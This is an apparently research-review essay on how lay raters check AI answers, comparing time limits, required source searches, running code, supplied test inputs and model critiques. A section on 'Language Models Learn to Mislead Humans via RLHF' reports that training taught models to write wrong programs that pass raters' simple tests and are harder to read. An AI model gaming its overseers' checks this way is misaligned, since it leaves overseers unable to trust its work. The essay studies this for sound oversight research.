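More time doesn't always produce better labels. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that time limits improved crowdworkers' judgments of whether a document was relevant to a search. Agreement with editors' labels was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. In the thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, which includes the same work, Maddalena suggests that too much time may lead to distraction or attract lazy workers. However, relevance is easier to judge quickly than truth. *In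 Crowd Veritas* (2025), which studies crowdworkers' judgments of whether statements are true, still lists a test of fixed time limits as future work.

Voting doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake. In the worked example, 70 of the 100 answers are right. Suppose the unaided raters' errors are independent and tripling their time would make them as good as the raters using protocol B. The last three options below each take the same amount of labour.

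| Labels per answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast label | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Three fast labels, majority vote | 65% | 3% | 79% |
| Three fast labels, approve only if all agree | 22% | 27% | 75% |
| One slow label | 30% | 10% | 84% |

The majority vote raises accuracy, but it also raises false acceptance, because voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common, and in this example most verdicts on a typical wrong answer are approvals. Requiring all three raters to approve fixes this but causes many more false rejections. The slow label is more accurate than the majority vote as long as the extra time brings false acceptance below 48%. If the extra time has as little effect as in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the fast labels are the better choice.

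For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues paid about 33 cents per timed answer and 73 cents per untimed one, including bonuses. Five timed answers cost $1.64, and at least three of the five were right on only 50.1% of the questions. A single untimed answer cost less than half as much and was right 91% of the time. Counting the most popular option instead of requiring a majority would raise the timed readers' accuracy somewhat, because wrong votes can split among three wrong options. It wouldn't help raters who only approve or reject an answer, because they have only one wrong verdict to choose.

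The untimed answers were cheap because raters could answer 20 questions after reading a text once. If each text had only one question and took 20 minutes to read, each answer would cost $5.30 at the same pay of about $16 an hour, enough for 16 timed answers. Untimed answers are therefore most economical when a developer can ask many questions about the same material.

Another way to save money is to give raters extra time on only some cases. Rastogi and colleagues proved that, if extra time helps when the model has low confidence but not when it has high confidence, the best plan is to give the high-confidence cases the minimum time and the low-confidence ones the rest. This plan is a poor fit for confident wrong answers, which would get the least scrutiny and may also be the hardest to catch. In the second experiment, people working without advice were right on 61.8% of the cases that the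 model got wrong with low confidence, but on only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence, perhaps because the same facts misled both people and the model.

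## Requiring raters to check claims against sources

Extra time is most useful when raters use it to learn something new. Developers can require verification, which means raters can't submit a label until they have looked up at least one claim in an outside source and recorded what they found, for example by pasting a link.

Many labelling tools have a search button or display citations, but raters can ignore both. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each. Each question appeared with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot and a button that opened a Google search. People over-relied on the chatbot even though it was wrong on about half the questions. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer. Visiting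 more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy.

People who check only when they doubt an answer will miss the most convincing errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' reasons for checking included bad experiences with AI and broken or irrelevant links. A confident wrong answer with working links gives no such warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Participants who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, and they spent less time on the wrong ones.

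Citations can make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong recommendations when they thought none of the cited sources supported the advice, but only 35% when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so their opinion of the advice may have influenced whether they thought the sources supported it.

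### Five steps in a check

To check an answer, a rater has to:

1. pick a claim that determines whether the answer is right;
2. search for it;
3. judge whether the source is reliable;
4. compare the source with the claim;
5. decide whether to approve the answer.

Suppose an answer says the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1920. A rater who knows no history can reject it in under a minute, because there is only one claim to check, almost any search will find a reliable source, and the date given there, 28 June 1919, plainly contradicts the answer.

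Some dates are harder to check. Yazan and colleagues asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, but the researchers had the chatbot answer 2000 because that was the most common misleading answer in search results. A rater who searches for the date may therefore find support for the wrong answer.

Legal exceptions are even harder to check. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it says. US courts generally exclude it, but one exception covers "excited utterances", which are statements about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. Suppose a bystander tells a police officer, 40 minutes after a crash, that a van ran a red light, and a model answers that the exception applies. A rater can search and confirm that the exception exists, that a crash can be a startling event and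 that the statement must be about it. But the answer also depends on whether this bystander was still under stress after 40 minutes, which the rater can't settle by searching.

Lay raters may start by checking a claim that is true but irrelevant, such as the definition of hearsay, and they may word their search in a way that favours the answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's search terms tended to favour what they already believed, although only 8% of participants in one of the studies said they wanted to confirm their beliefs. Participants randomly assigned to search for "nuclear energy is good" also ended up with a more favourable view of nuclear energy than those assigned to search for "nuclear energy is bad".

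Search terms also affect the quality of the sources people find. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded what people typed when checking false news articles. Searches that used the article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable news site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included this phrase returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Raters who paste a sentence from a model's answer into a search engine could also get unreliable sites.

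Even with good sources, raters may overlook a mismatch between a source and the question. Yazan and colleagues asked which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. The correct answer was "none", but there were reports of investments by other kinds of company in 2025 and by global investment firms in other years. Raters have to check that a single source meets every condition in the question.

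Raters may also check one model against another without intending to, because many search tools now give AI-written answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 60% of people with an AI search tool made only one query before deciding, and almost half chose wrongly on a task that was difficult for the model. Yazan and colleagues, however, found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. A second model is useful when it doesn't share the first one's error, so a protocol should specify whether raters may count a second model as a source.

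### An experiment with 20 minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues tested checking on specialist questions in the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and worded the questions so that searching for the exact text wouldn't turn up the answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models, answered 36 of the 48 correctly.

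For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI and gave a final estimate. Experience in medicine, law or constructed languages did not significantly affect their performance.

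A random half of the participants also received research guidelines, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In an example from the extended paper, the task was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. The guidelines sensibly suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options, but they also suggested looking for a better translation than either, which could not help anyone choose between them.

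| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Research with guidelines | 73% |
| Research without guidelines | 74% |
| Always choosing GPT-4's answer | 75% |

The guidelines made no significant difference (p = 0.19). Scores varied so little within each group that a true benefit of more than two points is unlikely. Neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers without reading anything, despite about 16 hours of research per person. However, everyone did research, so the experiment can't show how accurate people would have been if they had only read GPT-4's answers.

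Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less overall for wrong answers. The guidelines did not make participants more discerning. People who received them gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, and just as much in its wrong ones.

The guidelines were part of the problem. For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six suggested questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, 39% would, as would 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every list had at least one useful question, but anyone who tried to work through all six in 20 minutes had just over three minutes for each.

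The guidelines may also have done some harm. Among the first 67 participants, people with guidelines scored 72% and people without them scored 74%, a significant difference. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who scored 75% with guidelines and 74% without. By then Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers, so it isn't clear whether the new instructions or the bonus removed the difference, or whether the second group was too small to show it.

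### Why finding nothing increased confidence

Participants' notes suggest how research made them more confident in wrong answers. One person working on a hearsay question thought the evidence met several exceptions and saw no reason to choose the other option. Another found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and concluded that it must be right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs.

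Finding nothing against an answer can be good evidence for it, but only if a search would probably have exposed an error. Let p be the share of answers that are right and s the share of wrong answers that research exposes. If research never turns up a false objection to a right answer, then

P(right, given that nothing was found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If 75% of answers are right before any research, as in the experiment, and research exposes 80% of errors, an answer that survives research is 94% likely to be right. If research exposes only 10% of errors, the likelihood is 77%, barely above the original 75%. Research exposes nearly all errors about the date of a treaty. It may expose very few in answers to the hearsay question, and raters who don't know the law have little way of telling how many it misses.

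Confirming individual claims can mislead raters into accepting a wrong answer. A legal answer may define the terms correctly and quote the right rule, but be wrong because it misapplies that rule to the facts. If five of its six claims are true, a rater who checks one at random will find support five times out of six.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple protocols they tested, on two-option questions in difficult fields. Twenty minutes may not be enough to learn the relevant law or surgery, even with good guidance. Results could differ where checking is easier. A current model would probably write better guidelines, but it would also make fewer easy mistakes, so the remaining errors might be harder to find.

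### When searching helps

Requiring raters to search has worked better for news. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers rated how misleading 368 articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some only read the article, while others also had to search for evidence and submit their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. Four journalists, who also had to search, provided the reference ratings.

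| Measure | No search | Required search |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one lay rater and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 |

Two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65, so requiring a search closed about 31% of the gap between lay raters and journalists on this measure. The gain was larger when the researchers averaged several ratings. Ratings cost $0.50 without a search and $1 with one, so matching one journalist cost about $4 either way. But eight raters who searched ($8) could match two journalists, which even 54 raters who didn't search ($27) failed to do. Searching seems to have reduced errors that the raters shared, which averaging can't remove.

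Some of the improvement may have come from differences between the raters rather than from searching. Of the people assigned to search, 28% passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who weren't, so the searchers who remained may have been more diligent. Raters also saw the articles weeks or months after publication, when there was more evidence to find. On political articles from one of the two collections, even 54 raters who searched did not match three journalists.

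Aslett and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In five experiments, they encouraged or required people to search before judging popular news articles, and used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as reference labels. Searching raised the share of people who believed false articles by 6 to 7 percentage points in the first four experiments and by 11 in the fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

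In the fifth experiment, searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points. So it may have made people more willing to believe news in general, the reverse of the shift under protocol A. But in the second experiment, searching raised belief in false articles by 7 points and belief in true ones by only 2, which was not significant. There, searching seems to have made people worse at telling true articles from false ones.

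The two sets of results may be compatible. Resnick and colleagues used a correlation to measure whether lay raters and journalists ranked articles similarly, and it wouldn't change if every lay rating moved towards approval by the same amount. Their raters also had to pass a quiz on the instructions and submit a link. The age of the articles probably doesn't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues found a similar effect three to six months after publication.

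Source quality may matter more. False belief increased mainly among people whose search results included unreliable sites, and people who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This comparison was not randomised, because people's search terms affected which sites they saw. If source quality is the explanation, searching should be safer when a model has just invented an error, since websites are unlikely to repeat it, than when the model has learned a popular misconception from the web.

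Two smaller studies are more favourable to searching. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The reported comparison covers only misinformation, so it can't show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious in general. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared search results with model-written explanations in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. Both led to similar accuracy, but people over-relied on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them search results alone, which suggests that a required check should send raters to the sources themselves.

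Some people benefit more from searching than others. *CANDY* (2025) tested people on Chinese misinformation. In one group, accuracy with web search ranged from 68.7% to 85.7% across education levels. A developer could therefore test how well raters search before relying on their checks.

### Searching before seeing the answer

Raters might search more impartially if they didn't know the model's answer. Rastogi and colleagues found that hiding a model's advice helped people avoid its errors, though their participants did no research. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as in the main groups, but individual scores varied much more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

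One explanation is that GPT-4's answers helped weaker researchers and hindered stronger ones. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so the top scorers may just have been unusually capable.

Hiding the model's answer could reduce false acceptance even if it doesn't raise accuracy. Suppose people who search without seeing the answer are right 73% of the time, their errors are unrelated to the model's, and the developer approves the model's answer only when it matches theirs. If each question has two options, the developer would approve 27% of the model's wrong answers, whereas someone who always defers to the model would accept all of them. The developer would also reject 27% of the model's right answers, so an expert would need to settle the disagreements, which would be about 39% of cases if the model is right 75% of the time. In practice, the same questions are often hard for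 both people and models, so more of the model's errors would get through.

This procedure is harder to use with long answers, because raters need to know which claims to check. A form could present each claim as a neutral question, such as "When did the countries sign the Treaty of Versailles?", and show the model's answer only after the rater has searched.

Leung and Urminsky's experiments give some support for neutral wording. People's later opinions depended less on their earlier ones when everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" than when they chose their own search terms. Asking for a second search did not help. In another experiment, the researchers assigned people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The two groups' opinions differed about half as much when people were asked beforehand to consider how the opposite search might have changed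 their views. These experiments measured opinions rather than accuracy, so neutral wording still needs to be tested on answers known to be right or wrong.

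## Having raters run the code

When a model's answer is a computer program, raters can check it by running it, without consulting a source. An execution protocol requires them to run the program on at least one input and record the input, the actual output and the correct output before they can submit a label. An optional run button is a weaker measure. Automatic tests produce the label without a rater, but somebody must first work out the correct outputs.

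*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code. Scientists mentioned running the code to see whether it produced errors in 52.8% of the accounts, but mentioned using a set of tests in only 2.8%. A program can run without errors and still give the wrong result.

### What a run can show

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a function that should accept two strings of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as "aa_bb", and reject everything else. A faulty version also accepts "aa_bb_cc". A rater would find the fault by running the program on "aa_bb_cc", but not by trying an empty string or "aa bb", since it correctly rejects both.

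A single wrong output proves that a program is faulty, but right outputs prove only that it works on the inputs the rater tried. If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs a rater might try, n independent tests catch it with probability

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Raters in the main experiment described below wrote 2.4 tests per program on average in a pilot, and the full test sets averaged 34.

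| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Caught by 2.4 tests | Caught by 10 tests | Caught by 34 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 89% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 40% | 83% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 29% |

A few runs will usually catch a program that is badly broken but miss one that fails only in unusual cases. Suppose half of all programs are correct. If the faulty ones fail on half of all inputs, a program that passes 2.4 tests is 84% likely to be correct. If they fail on 5% of inputs, it is only 53% likely to be correct, barely more than the 50% before testing.

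The formula overestimates how well raters catch wrong programs. It treats the tests as independent, but someone who types in three short lists of small numbers has run nearly the same test three times. It also assumes that raters recognise a wrong output when they see one. If they do so only 70% of the time, 2.4 tests catch 64% of the programs that fail on half of all inputs, instead of 81%. Raters can also mistake correct outputs for wrong ones, and a rater who does so 5% of the time would reject 12% of correct programs.

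### Running code compared with reading it

Reading is a poor way to tell whether code works. In *SCCGBench* (2026), which tests AI-written code that calls web services, two annotators judged by eye whether programs could run successfully. They agreed with an automatic check only 55% of the time, barely better than chance (0.05 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect), and tended to think broken code would run. Because they agreed closely with each other, a developer who checked only that agreement would have thought the labels were good.

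That suggests running the code should help, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to judge the same AI-written programs with and without running them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. On its website, people asked for a program, saw two models' versions running side by side, and voted for the better one. Everyone whose vote counted had run the code, so the study has no comparison group of people who only read it.

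Zhuo and colleagues compared AI judges with and without the results of running the code, such as a screenshot. With the results, agreement with the human votes rose for 13 of 15 models. GPT-4o's agreement, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Agreement fell for the other two models, by about 8 and 10 points. The gains were largest for diagrams, where a fault is often visible at a glance. But the people had seen the programs run before voting, so a judge that also sees the results should agree with them more often, even if both miss the same hidden bug.

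An older and much smaller experiment shows that people can have a run button and still accept a wrong program. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 students and engineers five AI-written solutions to each of two tasks. One group had an ordinary run button, and the other had an editor that continuously displayed the values the program computed. All six failures to judge the code correctly in time were in the run-button group, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

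Three of those failures were false acceptances. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, returning the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. One person never ran the code. The other two each ran only one of the five solutions, on the input provided, and missed that it handled ties wrongly, although other solutions gave different results. One of these two had relied partly on an incorrect comment in the code that it resolved ties alphabetically. Requiring one run would not have prevented these two errors, but requiring raters to run several solutions on the same input might have.

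### Training a model against raters' checks

The studies above concern programs from models that had not been trained to satisfy the people checking them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of such training using a reading task and a programming task.

| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | QuALITY, cut to two options | APPS, a set of algorithm problems |
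| What raters judged | An answer and an argument for it | A Python program |
| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tools | The story | A window for running the program on their own tests |
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |
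| Reference label | Answer chosen by untimed readers | Whether the program passed every test |

The raters were better prepared than most. The researchers started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and had each judge ten practice items. They then dropped people who blindly agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers. Those who remained earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 for reading, and up to $9 for programming). The programming raters all had experience with Python, so none was strictly a lay rater.

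For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of answers to QuALITY questions. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers on any subject.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the other task, so they imitated the raters' method. In the pilot, raters had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests that avoided large numbers and long strings. The researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). The full set of tests had a lower correlation with raters' verdicts (0.49).

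Raters then judged the model's answers from before and after this training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written them. They rated how confident they were that each answer was right, and the researchers counted confidence above 50% as approval.

| | Reading, QuALITY reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
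| False acceptance after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in overall approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

Raters approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the share of correct answers barely rose. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model's rate was not measured on harder questions. Nine of the ten programming raters and over 70% of the reading raters made more errors when judging the trained model, so the results were not due to a few gullible people.

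The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

### How wrong programs passed the tests

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three, four or five of a rater's tests, even though the model had no access to those tests. One program passed four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. It would pass four tests drawn at random from that set about once in 200 draws.

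The raters' tests were simple cases rather than a random sample, and training had rewarded the model for getting simple cases right. Training had therefore lowered p for the inputs raters choose, but not necessarily for others. Suppose a program fails on 40% of all inputs but on only 2% of the simple ones. A rater who writes 2.4 simple tests will catch it 5% of the time, and one who writes ten will catch it 18% of the time. Drawing 2.4 tests from the whole range of inputs would catch it 71% of the time. Adding more simple tests is therefore a weak remedy when the model has been trained to pass them.

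Training also made the code harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and their branches and loops were more tangled. Raters who couldn't follow the logic depended more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, raters quickly found that kind of mistake in the original model's program. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such mistake and passed all five tests that the rater wrote.

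Wen and colleagues also trained models on the reference labels, rewarding programs only if they passed every test. Raters then judged a subset of 160 questions. More of the answers were correct, and false acceptance rose much less than under the narrower rewards. On the programming task, raters' confidence also matched their accuracy better. The main problem was therefore probably what the reward measured, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

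*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), which uses an AI judge instead of people, makes a related comparison between two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. One version was rewarded for passing tests, and the other was rewarded based on the verdicts of a strong AI judge that read the code without running it. Running their programs showed a clear difference between the two models. Both results suggest that a check used in training has to be at least as hard to satisfy as the task.

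### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code for the reading half of the study and found that the model had seen only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, the missing text made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models had not seen the story at all. Without the full story, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so training could only make its arguments more persuasive. The original paper did not mention either restriction.

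Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the QuALITY reward, so nobody has shown how often raters would accept wrong answers from the model trained on full stories.

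A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, especially at companies with less computing power. They also say they withheld the stories from the reward model because busy raters can't check long sources either. Their reply may describe some real training, but it doesn't show that a developer who supplies the necessary text would get the same result.

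The programming result is more reliable. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, or word fragments. The tight limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The design also deliberately and openly rewarded passing two simple tests, which is enough to explain why wrong programs passed simple tests.

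The programming result casts doubt on the fourth premise, that a protocol's gains last when a developer trains on the labels. The raters had the same tools, time and pay before and after the model was trained, but the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Overall correctness barely changed, so training had largely replaced errors the raters could catch with errors they couldn't.

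Running code may still help raters. All the programming raters could run it, so the experiment had no comparison group that only read the code. Such raters might have accepted even more wrong programs, particularly after training made the programs harder to follow. The reward also came from two fixed tests that imitated the raters' tests, not from the raters' verdicts, which vary more and may be harder to exploit. The results come from ten skilled students and a small model that is now old. Novices might write even simpler tests, while a current model would solve more of the problems and probably make subtler errors on the rest.

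### Supplying the tests

If raters choose easy inputs, a developer could give them harder ones, such as empty lists, ties, negative numbers and very long strings. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, 15 experienced programmers each did three tasks, each time trying to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from MBPP, a set of short programming problems with known solutions. Participants could run the code in every condition. They succeeded 40% of the time when working alone, and 84% of the time when the system first showed them two tests and asked whether each expected output was right. They did not take significantly longer with the tests.

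Besides the tests, raters had help from the system, which removed programs that contradicted their answers. They usually had three or four programs left to examine instead of five. This is a legitimate part of the protocol, but it means the gain can't be credited to better test inputs alone. It also means that when a rater gives a wrong answer about a test, the system removes the correct program.

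In a third condition, participants had to supply the expected output themselves, and their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than working alone. One test asked for the smallest missing number, counting from 0, in the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the correct output, 0, agreed with it. When the system hid the output, half of the participants answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with 3 if the system had shown it to them.

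Raters can therefore defer to supplied outputs, which is the problem the protocol was meant to prevent. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that this risk was large for more abstract checks. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output, for example that a list is sorted and has no repeats. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by older GPT models, half of them wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both. Plain English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations raised the programmers' confidence compared with no explanation, and the programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones. An assertion has to hold for every input, so it is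 probably harder to judge than the result for one short list.

Leaving the whole job to a model doesn't solve this. For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. About 59% failed at least a quarter of the tests and so were fairly easy to catch. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault for each model and task, and had a language model write tests for those programs. They then selected tests by coverage, or how much of the code the tests run.

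The selected tests made between 32% and 39% of the faulty programs produce a wrong output, but flagged only 1–2% of them as faulty. The model had often recorded the wrong output as the expected one. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a model that sees a buggy program treats the bug as intended and writes tests that confirm it. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the program and gave the model only the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 points on average. A coverage report could therefore reassure raters without good reason, since it shows which lines ran and not whether the results were right.

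Generated tests did much better in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), catching 69% of 29 real bugs, while tests written by people caught 17.2%. But the model wrote its tests in the setting of a bug fix, with relevant context about the project, while the human tests were general-purpose. Existing tests can easily miss a new fault. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that AI-written changes to open-source projects could pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong, partly because new features often arrive without new tests.

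These results suggest dividing the work between the model and the rater. The model is fairly good at finding inputs that expose a fault but bad at deciding the correct output, which a person can often do if the input is small. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that divides the work this way for SQL database queries. The paper also provides the best evidence that people who can't read code can label it.

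One of the questions was "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. The system builds a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", and a correct one doesn't. The rater sees the question, the database and the possible outputs, and picks the right output without seeing the queries.

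To choose a database, the system generates many large random ones and keeps the one on which the likeliest queries disagree most usefully. It then deletes records until a person can take in what remains. Raters saw about eight records on average. After each response r, the system updates the probability of each query s with Bayes' rule:

P(s | r) ∝ P(s) × P(r | output of s)

Suppose the model gives one query a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and raters pick the correct output 72% of the time, as they did on average in the study. If one rater picks the second query's output, the probability that this query is right rises to 63%. If a second rater independently agrees, it rises to 82%. Raters can thus produce labels more reliable than their individual answers.

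Eleven students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree labelled 240 questions this way. Their labels were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first choice of Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the queries. The database experts who had originally labelled the questions were also right 75% of the time. Many of the experts' errors involved unusual cases, such as returning only one person when two were tied for youngest.

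The comparison may favour the students a little, because two of the researchers set the reference labels using the same tool. The method also can't select a correct query if the model hasn't written one, which was the case for 12% of the questions. Above all, the method depends on raters knowing what the output should be. Most people can see that no student called Alice owns both pets, but few could say what a tax program should return for someone with income in two countries.

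Supplied edge cases will probably help more than raters' own tests, as long as the inputs make competing programs disagree and the expected outputs come from people rather than from the program under test. Nobody has compared the two with lay raters while holding everything else constant. Zhong and colleagues also didn't train a model on the students' labels, so we don't know whether the gain would survive the kind of training that made raters' tests ineffective in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Two fixed tests were easy to pass without solving the problem. A developer should therefore generate new inputs for each program and keep some tests out of training to measure whether the model is improving on cases that raters never check.

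## Showing raters a model's critique or two opposing arguments

A well-chosen test input shows a rater where a program might fail. A model can similarly help raters check other kinds of answers by describing a possible error. Experiments on this idea use three setups.

- A critique is a text that points out possible errors in an answer. The rater reads it alongside the answer before giving a verdict.
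- In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the rater, usually called the judge, picks one.
- In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it, often after asking it questions.

Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline, because it resembles ordinary labelling, in which the rater hears only one side. They usually assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant instead defends the answer it would have given anyway.

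### Why a named error is easier to check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who reviews a conference schedule by checking individual requirements, such as the speakers' times and rooms. Suppose the schedule must meet 200 requirements and fails one. An organiser who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem. If a critic points out that one speaker is due in two rooms at 3 p.m., the organiser can confirm it with one check.

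Critiques could also help raters who don't know what to look for. Someone judging the answer about canned beans may never have heard of botulism, but they could look up a critique's claim that its spores can survive boiling water. A critique of the hearsay answer might be less helpful. If the objection is that the bystander was no longer under stress after 40 minutes, a lay rater still faces the same legal question.

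The main objection is that model critics report errors that don't exist and miss real ones. In the earlier example of 100 answers, suppose a critic finds a real error in 24 of the 30 wrong answers and reports a nonexistent error in 21 of the 70 right answers. Raters approve an answer unless they accept a criticism of it.

| Raters | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
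| Unaided | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Believe every criticism | 20% | 30% | 73% |
| Check every criticism, and accept 22 of the real errors and 4 of the invented ones | 27% | 6% | 88% |

Compared with raters who have no critic, raters who believe the critic accept far fewer wrong answers but are slightly less accurate overall. The benefit depends on whether raters can tell a real error from an invented one. Even careful raters approve the six wrong answers the critic missed, and the lack of criticism may make them less likely to look for errors themselves.

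### Critiques of summaries

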